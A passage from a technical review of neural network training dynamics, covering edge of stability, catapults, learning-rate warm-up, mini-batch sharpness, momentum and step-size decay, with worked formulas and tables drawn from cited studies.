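For small steps, the change in curvature has the same sign as −ef, as in Li, Wang and Li's equation for the output layer. The curvature therefore rises when the output is between 0 and y and falls otherwise.

A single run can pass through several regimes. Suppose the weights start large and the output has the wrong sign. The curvature falls as the weights shrink towards zero, which is a saddle point, and levels off as progress slows there. Then the output turns positive and the curvature rises. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) had already observed this sequence in real networks, with an early fall, a plateau, a rise and finally the edge of stability.

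Whether sharpness stops rising at the edge of stability depends on the flattest solution. At zero loss, sharpness is at least 2y/√n, so no solution is stable once the step size η exceeds √n/y. The network then oscillates indefinitely. With n = 1 and y = 2, this starts at η = 0.5. As η increases further, the network cycles through two values, then four, then eight, and becomes chaotic before training diverges at about η = 0.8.

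The two-weight network with target 1 is the case n = 1, where the limit is η = 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* gives an example of a catapult just below this limit, at η = 0.95. Starting near u = 1.6, v = 0.4, the loss jumps from 0.064 to 0.66 in two steps, and the curvature falls from 2.74 to 2.01, below the threshold of 2.11. No solution has a curvature below 2, so this run ends close to the flattest solution.

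The formula √n/y predicts that wide networks with ordinary weight scaling may never reach the edge. In fully connected ReLU networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Kalra and colleagues found that large initial weights kept sharpness from reaching the edge, even after the loss had fallen below 0.00001. Networks scaled so that their outputs start near zero skipped the early fall in sharpness, which rose from the beginning. The total size of the weights also fell and rose with sharpness, as the model predicts. The model fails to describe training at the edge, where its loss only oscillates because there is nothing else to fit, whereas a real network's loss keeps falling along other directions.

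### Warming up the step size

A step size that makes training diverge at the initial weights may be safe later. After the catapult in the table, λ is 1.00, so the divergence limit has risen from 2 to 4. The step size of 2.5 that made the earlier run diverge would now cause only a second catapult. Practitioners use this effect when they warm up the step size, raising it from near zero to its target over the first few hundred or thousand steps.

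Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, found that a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation diverged within three steps at a step size of 0.1. With a warm-up that reached 0.1 at step 1,000, it trained normally and its sharpness fell steadily along the way. In several networks, sharpness stayed close to 2/η for much of the warm-up, whatever its length, which suggests that the rising step size pushed sharpness down. Some Transformers, however, started below the 2/η threshold and still diverged, because their sharpness rose rapidly in the first few steps.

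Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that warm-up contributes very little beyond letting training tolerate a larger step size. They trained image classifiers and small language models over a grid of target step sizes and warm-up lengths. Except near the boundary where training failed, the result depended mainly on the target step size. Longer warm-up mostly raised the step size at which training failed, especially for networks with large initial weights.

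Their explanation uses the two-variable model of self-stabilisation, but allows α, the rate at which gradient flow changes sharpness, to be negative. If α is positive, sharpness rises while the growing step size lowers the threshold. Once they meet, catapults recur for the rest of the warm-up. If α is negative, sharpness is already falling, and the threshold must fall faster to reach it. Each catapult then leaves sharpness well below the threshold, and the next one comes only after the step size has grown considerably. With a slow enough warm-up, sharpness can fall by itself without a catapult.

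This suggests that starting the warm-up from zero wastes time. Kalra and Barkeshli instead start at the step size where the loss first rises, which they find by trial with about ten evaluations of the loss. If the target is twice that value, this shortens a warm-up of 1,000 steps to 500. The method doesn't work for their Transformers trained with SGD, which had no catapult at the start.

Adam makes warm-up more important. It divides each weight's step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, and at the first step some of those averages are almost zero. In one fully connected network, the preconditioned sharpness started near a million, while the threshold at a step size of 0.001 was 38,000. A large catapult also leaves large gradients in Adam's running average, which keeps later steps too small for a long time. Kalra and Barkeshli reduced the problem by starting the average at the first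 squared gradient. At Adam's usual setting of 0.999 for the average, this is equivalent to a warm-up whose first step is about 3% of full size.

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied warm-up in language models with 93 and 170 million weights. Sharpness was very low at the initial weights, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. When they cut the warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and stalled near the end of warm-up, and larger step sizes produced higher spikes. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak step size between about 0.0005 and 0.004, but stopped growing at 0.008.

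*Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) derives a similar schedule from a bound on curvature that is linear in how far the loss is above its minimum. As the loss falls, the bound falls and permits longer steps. Progressive sharpening is consistent with this, since curvature can rise while staying under a falling bound, but it limits how long the bound can be a good guide to the actual curvature.

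### Lower loss, sharper valley

Loss spikes also occur long after the start. Li, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, studied them in a tanh network with 20 units that fitted a curve, a small convolutional network, and an 11-layer VGG network. In close-ups of spikes in the first two, the loss rose while sharpness was above 2/η and fell once it was below. They attribute the climb to a "lower-loss-as-sharper" landscape, in which the downhill direction leads to higher curvature. Their example is

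L = (50x + 200)·y² − x + 5, for x above −4

This is the valley ½yx² − εy from the discussion of self-stabilisation, with a different scale and different names for the weights. The floor is at height 5 − x, and the curvature across it is 100x + 400. With η = 0.01, the weights become unstable at x = −2, where the floor is at height 7. The slope along x changes sign where the loss is 9, so the bouncing weights turn back towards the wide part of the valley when the loss rises above 9.

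The example explains why the loss climbs, but not why it then falls in far fewer steps than training needed to come down from the same loss at the beginning. To study this, Li and colleagues split the network's output, as a function of its input, into slow and fast waves. The change in output between the peak of a spike and its end consisted mostly of slow waves, much more so than the change from an early point in training with the same loss, or from a random displacement of the same length. Networks usually learn slow waves first, so on this account the loss falls quickly because the spike mostly damages what the network can relearn fastest.

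The reason is simpler in the catapult model. At step 7 of the table, ηλ is about 1.25, so each step removes three quarters of the error. A spike puts the error along the steepest direction, where gradient descent reduces it fastest once training is stable. Both accounts could be right if steep directions control the slow waves. Li and colleagues saw this when they moved the weights of a 500-unit network along its nine steepest directions, but they couldn't explain it.

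The same observation made them doubt that a smaller top eigenvalue explains better test results. They trained a network that did poorly on new data, then continued training it on the test data to find a nearby good solution. Moving the weights towards that solution along the steepest directions hardly changed the test loss, while moving them along the flat directions lowered it substantially. They conclude that the top eigenvalue is a good measure of stability but a poor one of performance on new data. Part of this result was to be expected, because two solutions that fit similar data can't lie far apart along a direction where the loss is steep. The test shows where the improvement lies, but it can't rule out that the spike that lowered the top eigenvalue also changed the flat directions. In Li and colleagues' runs, spikes went together with units whose input weights lined up, which makes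 a network behave like a smaller one. Whether such changes improve test results is a separate question, which concerns the solution that training selects.

### One spike or a recurring cycle

A catapult and one round of the cycle at the edge of stability can't be told apart from the loss curve alone, because the same push lowers sharpness in both. They differ in how sharpness came to exceed the threshold and what it does afterwards. In a catapult, the initial weights were too sharp for the step size, or someone raised the step size until the threshold fell below the current sharpness. One catapult can be enough to bring sharpness below the threshold, and sharpness then stays low unless gradient flow pushes it up again. In the cycle, the step size is constant and gradient flow keeps returning sharpness to the threshold, 2/η. Li and colleagues' spikes are part of this cycle, since sharpness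 was already hovering at the threshold when the spikes occurred. Unlucky mini-batches can also set off catapults, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catapults in SGD*.

The cause of the spikes in large language models is unsettled. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) tracked preconditioned sharpness in Transformers with billions of weights and found that instabilities coincided with surges in sharpness, mostly during warm-up. A rising step size would lower the threshold without any such surge, so warm-up alone can't explain this pattern. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists other proposed causes, including growth in the scores that attention assigns to words, and leaves open whether spikes in large runs are catapults.

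## Mini-batch training: sharpness peaks below the threshold

The threshold 2/η applies to steps computed from the whole data set. Most training uses small random batches instead, and sharpness then usually stops rising at a lower level. It may fall for much of the remaining run while the loss keeps going down.

*On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2018) described this pattern before the term "edge of stability" was introduced. They trained a four-layer convolutional network, a 32-layer residual network and a VGG network on CIFAR-10, and an LSTM on text. With a step size of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, the ten largest curvatures of the first two networks grew during the first few epochs (passes through the data), peaked, and then declined fairly steadily. Larger steps and smaller batches made the peak lower and earlier. Stronger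 momentum also lowered it.

One experiment tested whether the steps were too long for the curvature by moving the weights along the top eigenvector alone, by different multiples of the actual step. Over the first six epochs at η = 0.01, a double-length step raised the convolutional network's loss by 2.1% on average and a quadruple-length step by 11.1%, while a half-length step lowered it by about 2%. The actual step therefore carried the weights across the valley to a point with roughly the same loss.

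They also restarted this network after four epochs with a changed update. When the update moved the weights only along the top eigenvector, sharpness fell but the loss did not improve. When the update left out that direction, the loss fell about as far as in ordinary training and sharpness climbed higher. So movement along the top eigenvector was holding sharpness down, as it does in full-batch training.

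### The break-even point

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a stability condition that depends on batch size. They assumed that sharpness rises for as long as training is stable and falls when it isn't. Along the top eigenvector, the curvature h of a mini-batch's loss varies from batch to batch, with mean S (the sharpness) and variance v. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh, so on average it multiplies the squared error by

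(1 − ηS)² + η²v

The error stays bounded while this factor is at most 1, which rearranges to

S + v/S ≤ 2/η

The break-even point is the first moment in training when the two sides of the condition are equal. With the full batch, v is zero and the condition reduces to S ≤ 2/η. Smaller batches have a larger v, so they reach the limit at a lower sharpness.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the curvature of single examples has a standard deviation of c times its mean. For a batch of B examples from a large data set, v is then about c²S²/B, and sharpness can rise to

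S = (2/η) / (1 + c²/B)

With η = 0.01 and c = 5, the limits are:

| Batch size B | Highest stable sharpness |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100 |
| 100 | 160 |
| 400 | 188 |
| 1,600 | 197 |
| Full data set | 200 |

In the convolutional network, sharpness peaked at 26.27 with a step size of 0.1 and at 211.17 with 0.01, so a tenfold smaller step raised the peak eightfold. Both peaks are slightly above the full-batch threshold 2/η, which is 20 and 200 in these runs. This is probably because Jastrzębski and colleagues computed sharpness on a small part of the training data, which tends to overstate it. Their measurements are good evidence that the step size controls the peak, but we can't tell from them how far below 2/η it lies.

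Sharpness peaked early, at about 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Smaller batches also led training to regions where the gradients of different examples differed less. The total variance of the gradient, measured with a batch size of 128 for both runs, peaked at 5.56 when training with batches of 10 and at 10.86 with batches of 100.

The model covers only one direction and assumes that every example's loss has its minimum at the same point along it, so batches differ in curvature but not in the location of their minimum. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues objected that nobody had shown that the condition holds with equality throughout training, as S = 2/η nearly does in full-batch runs.

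### Batch sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a quantity that does level off at 2/η. A mini-batch step follows the gradient of that batch's loss, so they measured the curvature of the same batch's loss along that gradient. Writing g for a batch's gradient, H for the Hessian of its loss and E for the average over random batches, they defined

batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[|g|²]

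An example with two weights and two batches shows how batch sharpness can exceed the sharpness. Suppose the first batch's loss has curvature 200 along the first weight and none along the second, and the second batch's loss has the reverse. The full loss is their average, so its curvature is 100 in both directions. Each batch's gradient points along that batch's own steep direction, so batch sharpness is 200. With η = 0.01, full-batch descent reaches the minimum in one step. Mini-batch descent flips the sign of one weight at every step and never gets closer, so it is exactly at the edge of stability even though the sharpness is half the threshold of 2/η = 200.

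If each batch's loss is approximately quadratic, then when batch sharpness is above 2/η, a step on average raises the loss on the batch used to compute it. Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially when batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η.

*Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026), a plain-language account, averages the ratio gᵀHg/|g|² over batches, whereas the 2024 formula divides the average of gᵀHg by the average of |g|². Both give 200 in the two-batch example, but they can differ widely. For example, suppose there is a single weight, all batches have the same minimum, and nine batches in ten have curvature 1 while the tenth has curvature 10. The average of ratios is then 1.9 and the ratio of averages is 9.3. The true limit is 5.7, according to the break-even condition, which is exact in this case.

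With a step size of 0.25, the threshold is 8. The ratio of averages exceeds 8, yet the squared error shrinks by 27% per step on average. The theorem must therefore depend on conditions that this example doesn't meet, and a measured plateau at 2/η marks the edge only approximately.

### Two kinds of oscillation

Mini-batch training oscillates even where the curvature is far too low to cause instability. Consider the loss ½(x − a)² averaged over many examples whose targets a have mean 0 and variance 1. Every batch has curvature 1, so any step size η below 2 is stable. But each batch pulls the weight towards its own target. With one example per batch, the weight wanders around the minimum with variance η/(2 − η), which is 0.33 for η = 0.5, 1 for η = 1 and 19 for η = 1.9. The variance doesn't grow without limit until η reaches 2. Andreyev and Beneventano call this noise-driven oscillation and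 distinguish it from the curvature-driven kind, in which steps overshoot by more each time.

A tempting measurement fails to separate them. To second order, an average step changes the full loss by

−η|∇L|² + ½η²·E[gᵀH₀g]

where H₀ is the Hessian of the full loss. If the loss is hovering, this change is near zero, so E[gᵀH₀g]/|∇L|² must be near 2/η. That follows whatever the curvature is. In Andreyev and Beneventano's runs this ratio sat near 2/η for most of training, including the period when sharpness was still climbing.

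Their test is to change a setting in the middle of a run:

1. Save the weights at some point in training.
2. Continue from them with the old settings.
3. Continue from them again with a slightly larger step size or a slightly smaller batch.
4. Compare the two loss curves.

If the oscillation is noise-driven, the change makes it slightly larger and the run settles quickly, whereas if it is curvature-driven, the change causes a catapult. In the experiments, the change caused a catapult only when it was made after batch sharpness had reached 2/η.

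Varying step size or batch size alone doesn't reveal whether step size or batch noise is responsible, so Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied both together in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, restarting a 150-million-weight language model from saved checkpoints. Batch noise set the limit at small and medium batch sizes, and the familiar full-batch limit applied at large ones.

### Image classifiers at the stochastic edge

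Andreyev and Beneventano tracked batch sharpness in a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network. They trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error, and repeated some runs on images of house numbers and with 32,000 training images. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size. Full-batch sharpness rose only while batch sharpness was rising, then levelled off or declined. With smaller batches, it stopped rising at a lower value. They named this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

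The batch-size test is especially informative because changing the batch size does not itself change the full-batch loss, its sharpness or the threshold 2/η. Cutting the batch size in the middle of a run raised batch sharpness above the threshold and made the loss spike. Batch sharpness then settled back at 2/η, and full-batch sharpness ended up lower. Increasing the batch size lowered batch sharpness below the threshold, and progressive sharpening resumed. If full-batch sharpness determined stability, neither change would have had these effects.

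Catapults also happened without any change of settings. Batch sharpness is an average, so a run of unusually steep batches can still overshoot several times in a row. In the one-weight example with curvatures 1 and 10, a step size of 0.3 is stable on average because nine steps in ten shrink the error by 30%, but a steep batch doubles the error and flips its sign. Two steep batches in a row, which occur about once in a hundred steps, quadruple the error, and three in a row multiply it by eight.

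In a real network, such an excursion triggers self-stabilisation. Batch sharpness and the loss spike together, and batch sharpness then falls quickly. Progressive sharpening raises it back to 2/η, until the next unlucky streak.

The level where full-batch sharpness settles is harder to predict. Andreyev and Beneventano saw the plateau bend at a critical batch size, falling steeply as the batch shrank below that size and approaching the full-batch value above it. The break-even condition has the same bend, at about B = c². But they found that no single power of the batch size described the gap below 2/η, and that the plateau also depended on the run's history. They regard the plateau's level as an open problem.

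### How far below the threshold

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis offered an answer in April 2026, in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*. They added noise to the two-variable model of self-stabilisation, which follows the oscillation x along the top eigenvector and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. Let ζ be the error in a batch's gradient along that eigenvector, with mean 0 and variance σ². The rules become

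x_new = −(1 + ηy)·x − ηζ

y_new = y + η·(α − ½βx²)

As before, α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient.

Now suppose that the two variables settle into a steady pattern. The average of y no longer changes, so the second rule fixes the average of x² at 2α/β, the same value as without noise. The average of x² doesn't change either. Since the noise adds η²σ² to it at every step, the factor (1 + ηy)² must remove the same amount. If x² and y are uncorrelated and ηy is small, this factor is about 1 + 2ηȳ, where ȳ is the average of y, and the balance is

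2ηȳ · (2α/β) + η²σ² = 0

Solving for ȳ shows that sharpness sits below the threshold by

gap = ηβσ²/(4α)

So noise supplies part of the oscillation that holds sharpness down, without enlarging the average oscillation. The rest of the oscillation has to come from bouncing that shrinks a little at each step, which requires a sharpness below 2/η.

Take η = 0.01, α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, the values from the full-batch example. Because averaging over more examples reduces the noise, σ² is inversely proportional to the batch size. The last column solves the balance without assuming that ηy is small:

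| Batch size, relative | Noise variance σ² | Gap from the formula | Gap without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| ¼ | 0.4 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 1/10 | 1.0 | 50 | 100 |

At a variance of 1.0, the random displacement from one step is typically 0.01, as large as the balanced oscillation. With any more noise, the model has no steady state, because the noise alone pushes sharpness down faster than gradient flow can raise it. Sharpness then keeps falling until α, β or σ² changes.

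Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis tested the effect of batch size on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a step size of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. In a tanh network, sharpness levelled off at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. In a convolutional network, it levelled off at 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. The tanh network's gap varied as the batch size to the power −1.27, while the formula predicts −1. Part of this difference is expected because sampling without repeats from only 5,000 images makes the noise fall somewhat faster than 1/B as the batch size B grows.

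Andreyev and Beneventano found no power law, but they measured the gap from a different baseline. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis subtracted the mini-batch sharpness from the full-batch plateau of 207.8, which gives a gap of 17 at batch size 50. Subtracting it from 2/η instead, as Andreyev and Beneventano did, gives a gap of 9 at batch size 50 and a negative gap at 1,000. One gap can therefore follow a power law even if the other does not.

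### Where the formula should fail

The derivation assumes that the Hessian, α, β and the noise constant stay fixed over the whole period, that α is positive, that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold, and that the loss has small fourth derivatives. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis found in simulations that x² and y are nearly uncorrelated, and they proved that the noisy model tracks real training. But the proof, like the one for the noise-free model, covers only about one cycle. A steady average takes many cycles, so using the model to explain the plateau means assuming that it stays accurate for longer than the proof covers. The proof also requires the total noise to stay below a limit, which is about 0.1 in the worked example, up to an unstated constant. The case with a quarter of the batch size may already exceed that limit.

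The predicted size of the gap remains untested because α is hard to measure. The theory needs the value of α on the smooth path that the weights oscillate around. When α was measured at the weights themselves, it was often negative, which would put the predicted sharpness above the threshold instead of below it. The comparison with experiment therefore used βσ², rescaled to match the measured gap at batch size 50. It confirms the trend with batch size but not the factor multiplying βσ².

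If α and β are constant, the formula predicts that the gap grows with the step size η. But with batches of 200, the measured gap shrank from 4.27 to 2.29 as η grew from 0.005 to 0.02. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* suggests that smaller steps let training reach sharper regions, where α and β differ. That is plausible, but it means the formula can't predict the effect of a new step size without measuring α and β again.

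A deeper uncertainty is which kind of randomness lowers sharpness. The break-even model lets batches differ only in curvature, and Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis let them differ only in where they pull. Real batches differ in both. Including the variance v of the batch curvature in the same balance gives

gap = ηv/2 + ηβσ²/(4α)

Both terms shrink as 1/B, so the measured slope supports either equally well. *Stochastic learning flow* also includes both. It describes many repeated runs by their average weights and the spread around them. In this description, differences in curvature between batches lower the point at which the spread becomes unstable. Its predictions broke down in networks where the spread became strongly non-Gaussian.

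Andreyev and Beneventano replaced batches of 16 with full-batch gradients plus artificial noise. When the noise came from randomly reweighting the training examples, which keeps the differences in curvature, sharpness stopped well below 2/η. When they added ordinary Gaussian noise to the gradient instead, sharpness rose to 2/η, as it does in full-batch training.

This suggests that the curvature term matters most, but it doesn't refute the other term. Noise spread equally over all the weights puts very little along the top eigenvector, so the formula would also predict almost no gap. They say that noise with the covariance of real mini-batches also fails to lower sharpness, which would contradict the formula. But of the two Gaussian versions they describe, one keeps only the diagonal of that covariance and the other spreads the noise evenly. A clean test would add Gaussian noise of the right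 size along the top eigenvector alone.

### Momentum

With full-batch training, Polyak momentum raises the stability limit. With small batches it lowers it, as Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*. They trained image classifiers up to the size of ResNet-18 with squared error and recorded where batch sharpness levelled off. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, where β now stands for the momentum coefficient, their plateaus correspond to these values:

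| Method | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 200 | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 20 | 2(1 + β)/η = 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 20 | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) = 136 |

On 8,000 images, "small" meant batches of 16 or fewer, and the plateau rose gradually between the two extremes.

The reversal comes from what momentum adds together. In full-batch training at the edge, momentum shortens the jumps because successive steps oppose each other. Random errors from different batches don't cancel in this way. Each one stays in the velocity for about 1/(1 − β) steps, so β = 0.9 acts like a step size ten times larger. For one direction with mean curvature S and batch variance v, the exact stability limit is

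S/(1 + β) + v/((1 − β)·S) = 2/η

Setting β to zero recovers the break-even condition. If the curvature of single examples again varies by five times its mean, training with a batch size of 100 can reach a sharpness of 160 without momentum but only 66 with β = 0.9. The two limits are equal at a batch size of 475, and momentum allows higher sharpness for larger batches. This reconciles the 2018 finding that momentum lowers the peak with the 2021 finding that it raises the plateau.

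As expected, in the mid-run test with batches of 16, a step size of 0.004 and momentum of 0.9, raising momentum to 0.95 or the step size to 0.0067 caused a loss spike, and batch sharpness settled at a lower level. A run with momentum of 0.9 and a step size of 0.001 reached about the same full-batch sharpness as a run without momentum at a step size of 0.01, but at different weights. Andreyev and colleagues have not proved that batch sharpness decides stability under momentum. They treat it as an indicator, and the mid-run spikes are the stronger evidence that the runs were at an edge of stability.

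### Why sharpness falls after the peak

Noise can lower sharpness gradually, with no spike in the loss. As the batches come to differ more from one another, full-batch sharpness drifts down while batch sharpness stays at 2/η. In the break-even formula with η = 0.01 and batches of 100, raising c² from 25 to 50 lowers the limit from 160 to 133. Andreyev and Beneventano conjecture that progressive sharpening increases the variation between batches at least as fast as it increases the sharpness. Sharpness can also fall because the gap ηβσ²/(4α) widens. The gap doubles if α halves while the noise stays the same. In both cases, a larger batch should make sharpness rise again. Gradient noise usually fades as the network fits its data, unless the labels are noisy, which affects the choice among minima.

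Catapults lower sharpness within a few steps and appear as spikes in the loss. A series of catapults can look like a gradual decline in sharpness when curves are averaged over several runs or smoothed over many steps, so distinguishing the two requires each run's unsmoothed loss curve.

Under cross-entropy, margins can grow without noise or instability. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, a convolutional network trained with cross-entropy reached a sharpness of 85 to 105 around step 4,000, well below the threshold of 200. By step 15,000, its sharpness had fallen to between 14 and 18, both with the full batch and with every mini-batch size. When the same network was trained with squared error, its sharpness stayed at a plateau whose level depended on the batch size.

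The early results probably reflect a mix of these causes. The height of the peak depended on step size and batch size, which suggests a stability limit. But in 2020 Jastrzębski and colleagues expected sharpness to decay towards zero with the cross-entropy loss, so the long decline after the peak is only weak evidence that mini-batch noise was still pushing sharpness down.

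## A sudden cut in the step size

Most training runs finish with a smaller step size than they used in the middle. When the step size drops, the loss usually falls within a few steps and sharpness starts to rise. The experimenter chooses when to make the cut, so cause and effect are easier to separate than in the runs above.

Cohen and colleagues trained their small tanh network with full-batch gradient descent at η = 2/200 until sharpness had settled near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness began to rise immediately and stopped at 300. In a convolutional ReLU network, and in both networks under cross-entropy, sharpness also rose after the cut until it reached the new threshold or training ended.

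Cutting the step size to 2/300 raises the stability limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. Before the cut, the oscillation along the top eigenvector lowered sharpness as fast as progressive sharpening raised it. At the new step size, a curvature of 200 gives a multiplier of 1 − 200 · 2/300 = −⅓, so the oscillation shrinks to a third of its size at every step. Sharpness then rises unopposed until it reaches 300, where the multiplier is −1 again. In the two-variable model of self-stabilisation, with α = 100 and β = 2,000,000, this rise takes about 150 steps.

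Part of the drop in the loss may be temporary. In that model the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss before the cut and almost nothing during the climb. Once sharpness has reached 300, an oscillation of the same average size as before the cut adds 0.015, because the valley is steeper. The lasting part of the drop comes from the weights having moved to a lower point on the valley floor in the meantime.

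### Two reasons for the drop

Mini-batch noise keeps the weights off the valley floor even well below the threshold, as in the one-weight example with random targets. In a direction of curvature λ, where the batch gradient has variance σ², the average squared displacement V stops changing when

V = (1 − ηλ)²·V + η²σ², so V = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ))

The noise therefore keeps the loss above the floor by ½λV, which is

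ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ))

The table shows how this lingering loss changes when η falls from 0.01 to 0.001, which raises the threshold from 200 to 2,000. The last column gives the number of steps it takes for 99% of the difference along the direction to disappear.

| Curvature λ | Lingering loss, η = 0.01 | Lingering loss, η = 0.001 | Reduction | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025σ² | 0.00025σ² | 10-fold | 2,300 |
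| 100 | 0.0050σ² | 0.00026σ² | 19-fold | 22 |
| 190 | 0.0500σ² | 0.00028σ² | 181-fold | 11 |

The curvature is the same before and after the cut in every row. The sudden part of the drop comes from the steep directions, and the loss falls most along those closest to the old threshold. Noise in the gentle directions also decreases, but over thousands of steps.

The second reason is that the weights can now enter narrower, lower regions. Noise across the valley pushes sharpness down, just as oscillation does, and a smaller step size weakens that push. In the two-variable model with noise, a variance of σ² = 1 holds sharpness at 100 when η = 0.01. Cutting η to 0.001 reduces the push to about a twentieth of its strength. If α, β and σ² stay the same, the averages then change as follows:

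| Steps after the cut | Loss from noise | Fall in loss along the floor | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0050 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0000 | 100 |
| 22 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0048 | 196 |

After 22 steps the noise is gone, while sharpness has barely changed. The descent into the narrower part of the valley takes about 1,000 steps to lower the loss by the same amount again. If α stayed constant, sharpness would keep rising to about 1,995, just under the new threshold. The third column covers only the direction in which noise had been blocking progress. In every other direction, progress is ten times slower because each step is ten times shorter.

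This slowdown makes the timing of the cut important. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, plotted the loss of an 11-layer VGG network around a point on its training path and found a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. To study how this shape affects training, they built an artificial loss with a wide valley and a narrow one. They ran gradient descent on it with a step size of 2.5, which they cut to 0.25 at step 650, 700 or 750. The loss was similar at all three steps, but the time to convergence differed drastically, because a run with an early cut had to cover the rest of the wide valley at the smaller step size. In a real network, cutting at epoch 500 instead of 250 gave better test accuracy, although accuracy had nearly levelled off before either cut.

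### Telling the two parts apart

The loss curve alone can't reliably separate the drop due to shrinking noise from the drop due to progress along the valley floor, because noise shrinks slowly in directions of low curvature. Measuring sharpness too helps, since shrinking noise doesn't change the curvature of a quadratic. Another test is to restore the old step size after the cut. The noise in the steep directions should return within a few steps, while any progress along the floor should remain.

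A third test averages the weights of several runs. If the runs sit at random points on the walls of one valley, their average lies near the floor, so the gap between the runs' average loss and the loss of the averaged weights measures the noise part. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, used this idea on a language model with 210 million weights. They trained it for 26,400 steps, then lowered the step size to zero over the next 6,600. For each way of lowering it, they did nine runs that saw the same text in different orders. They called the gap between the runs' average loss and the loss of the averaged weights the variance. The bias was the remaining difference in loss between the averaged weights and a reference model trained for almost twice as long.

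One family of schedules cut the step size immediately and then lowered it linearly. Deeper initial cuts left less variance but more bias, and an initial cut to 70% gave one of the best totals of the two. A sudden cut thus removes noise efficiently but gives up some of the progress that larger steps would have made. In a related experiment, Dremov and colleagues averaged four runs that had finished on different portions of text. The average did better than the individual runs but worse than a single longer run on all the text, because averaging removes noise but doesn't make up for the progress of longer training.

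### The river valley

Many language models are now trained with a warm-up, a long stretch at a constant step size, and a short decay at the end. The loss falls slowly during the constant stage and steeply during the decay, often ending lower than in a run whose step size declines gradually throughout. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing the loss as a deep valley with a river at the bottom. Large steps move the weights quickly downstream, but their noise keeps the weights high on the hillsides. The decay lets the weights descend to the river, and the loss then reflects the progress they had made downstream.

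A small calculation shows why the schedule works. Let the loss be 50x² − z, so that the curvature across the valley is 100 and the river falls by 1 for each unit of z. Suppose the noise across the valley has variance 1,000 and training lasts 1,000 steps:

| Step size | Fall along the river | Loss from noise | Net fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 throughout | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 throughout | 10.0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
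| 0.01 for 900 steps, then 0.001 | 9.1 | 0.26 | 8.84 |

For roughly the first 500 steps, the run with small steps has the lower loss, although it has made much less progress along the river. The third run reaches the same noise level as the small-step run within about 22 steps of the cut.

Wen and colleagues proved a general version. After k steps, the average loss is the loss at a point about ηk along the river plus (d − 1)ησ²/2, where d is the number of weights. For small steps, the one-direction formula above gives ησ²/4 per direction, half as much, but both are proportional to η. The proof requires a straight river, equal noise in all the steep directions and no noise along the river. It also assumes that the curvature hardly changes, so the theorem explains the noise part of the drop but not the rise in sharpness.

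To test this picture, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued for another 5 billion, once with a constant step size and once with a decaying one. For each continuation, they computed the loss at points on the straight line between the weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens. With the constant step size, the loss was lower partway along the line than at either end. With the decaying step size, the loss fell smoothly from the start of the line to the end.

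Developers who want to continue training after the step size has decayed usually return to the weights from before the decay. In their new schedule, Wen and colleagues instead continued from the weights after the decay and raised the step size again. With models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and about 200 billion tokens, this gave slightly lower loss than returning to the earlier weights, for the same amount of compute. So the decay had made progress that remained after the step size rose again. But the benefit depended on a short decay. A 0.6-billion-weight model that went through two full cosine schedules, in which the step size declines gradually, ended with a loss 0.04 higher.

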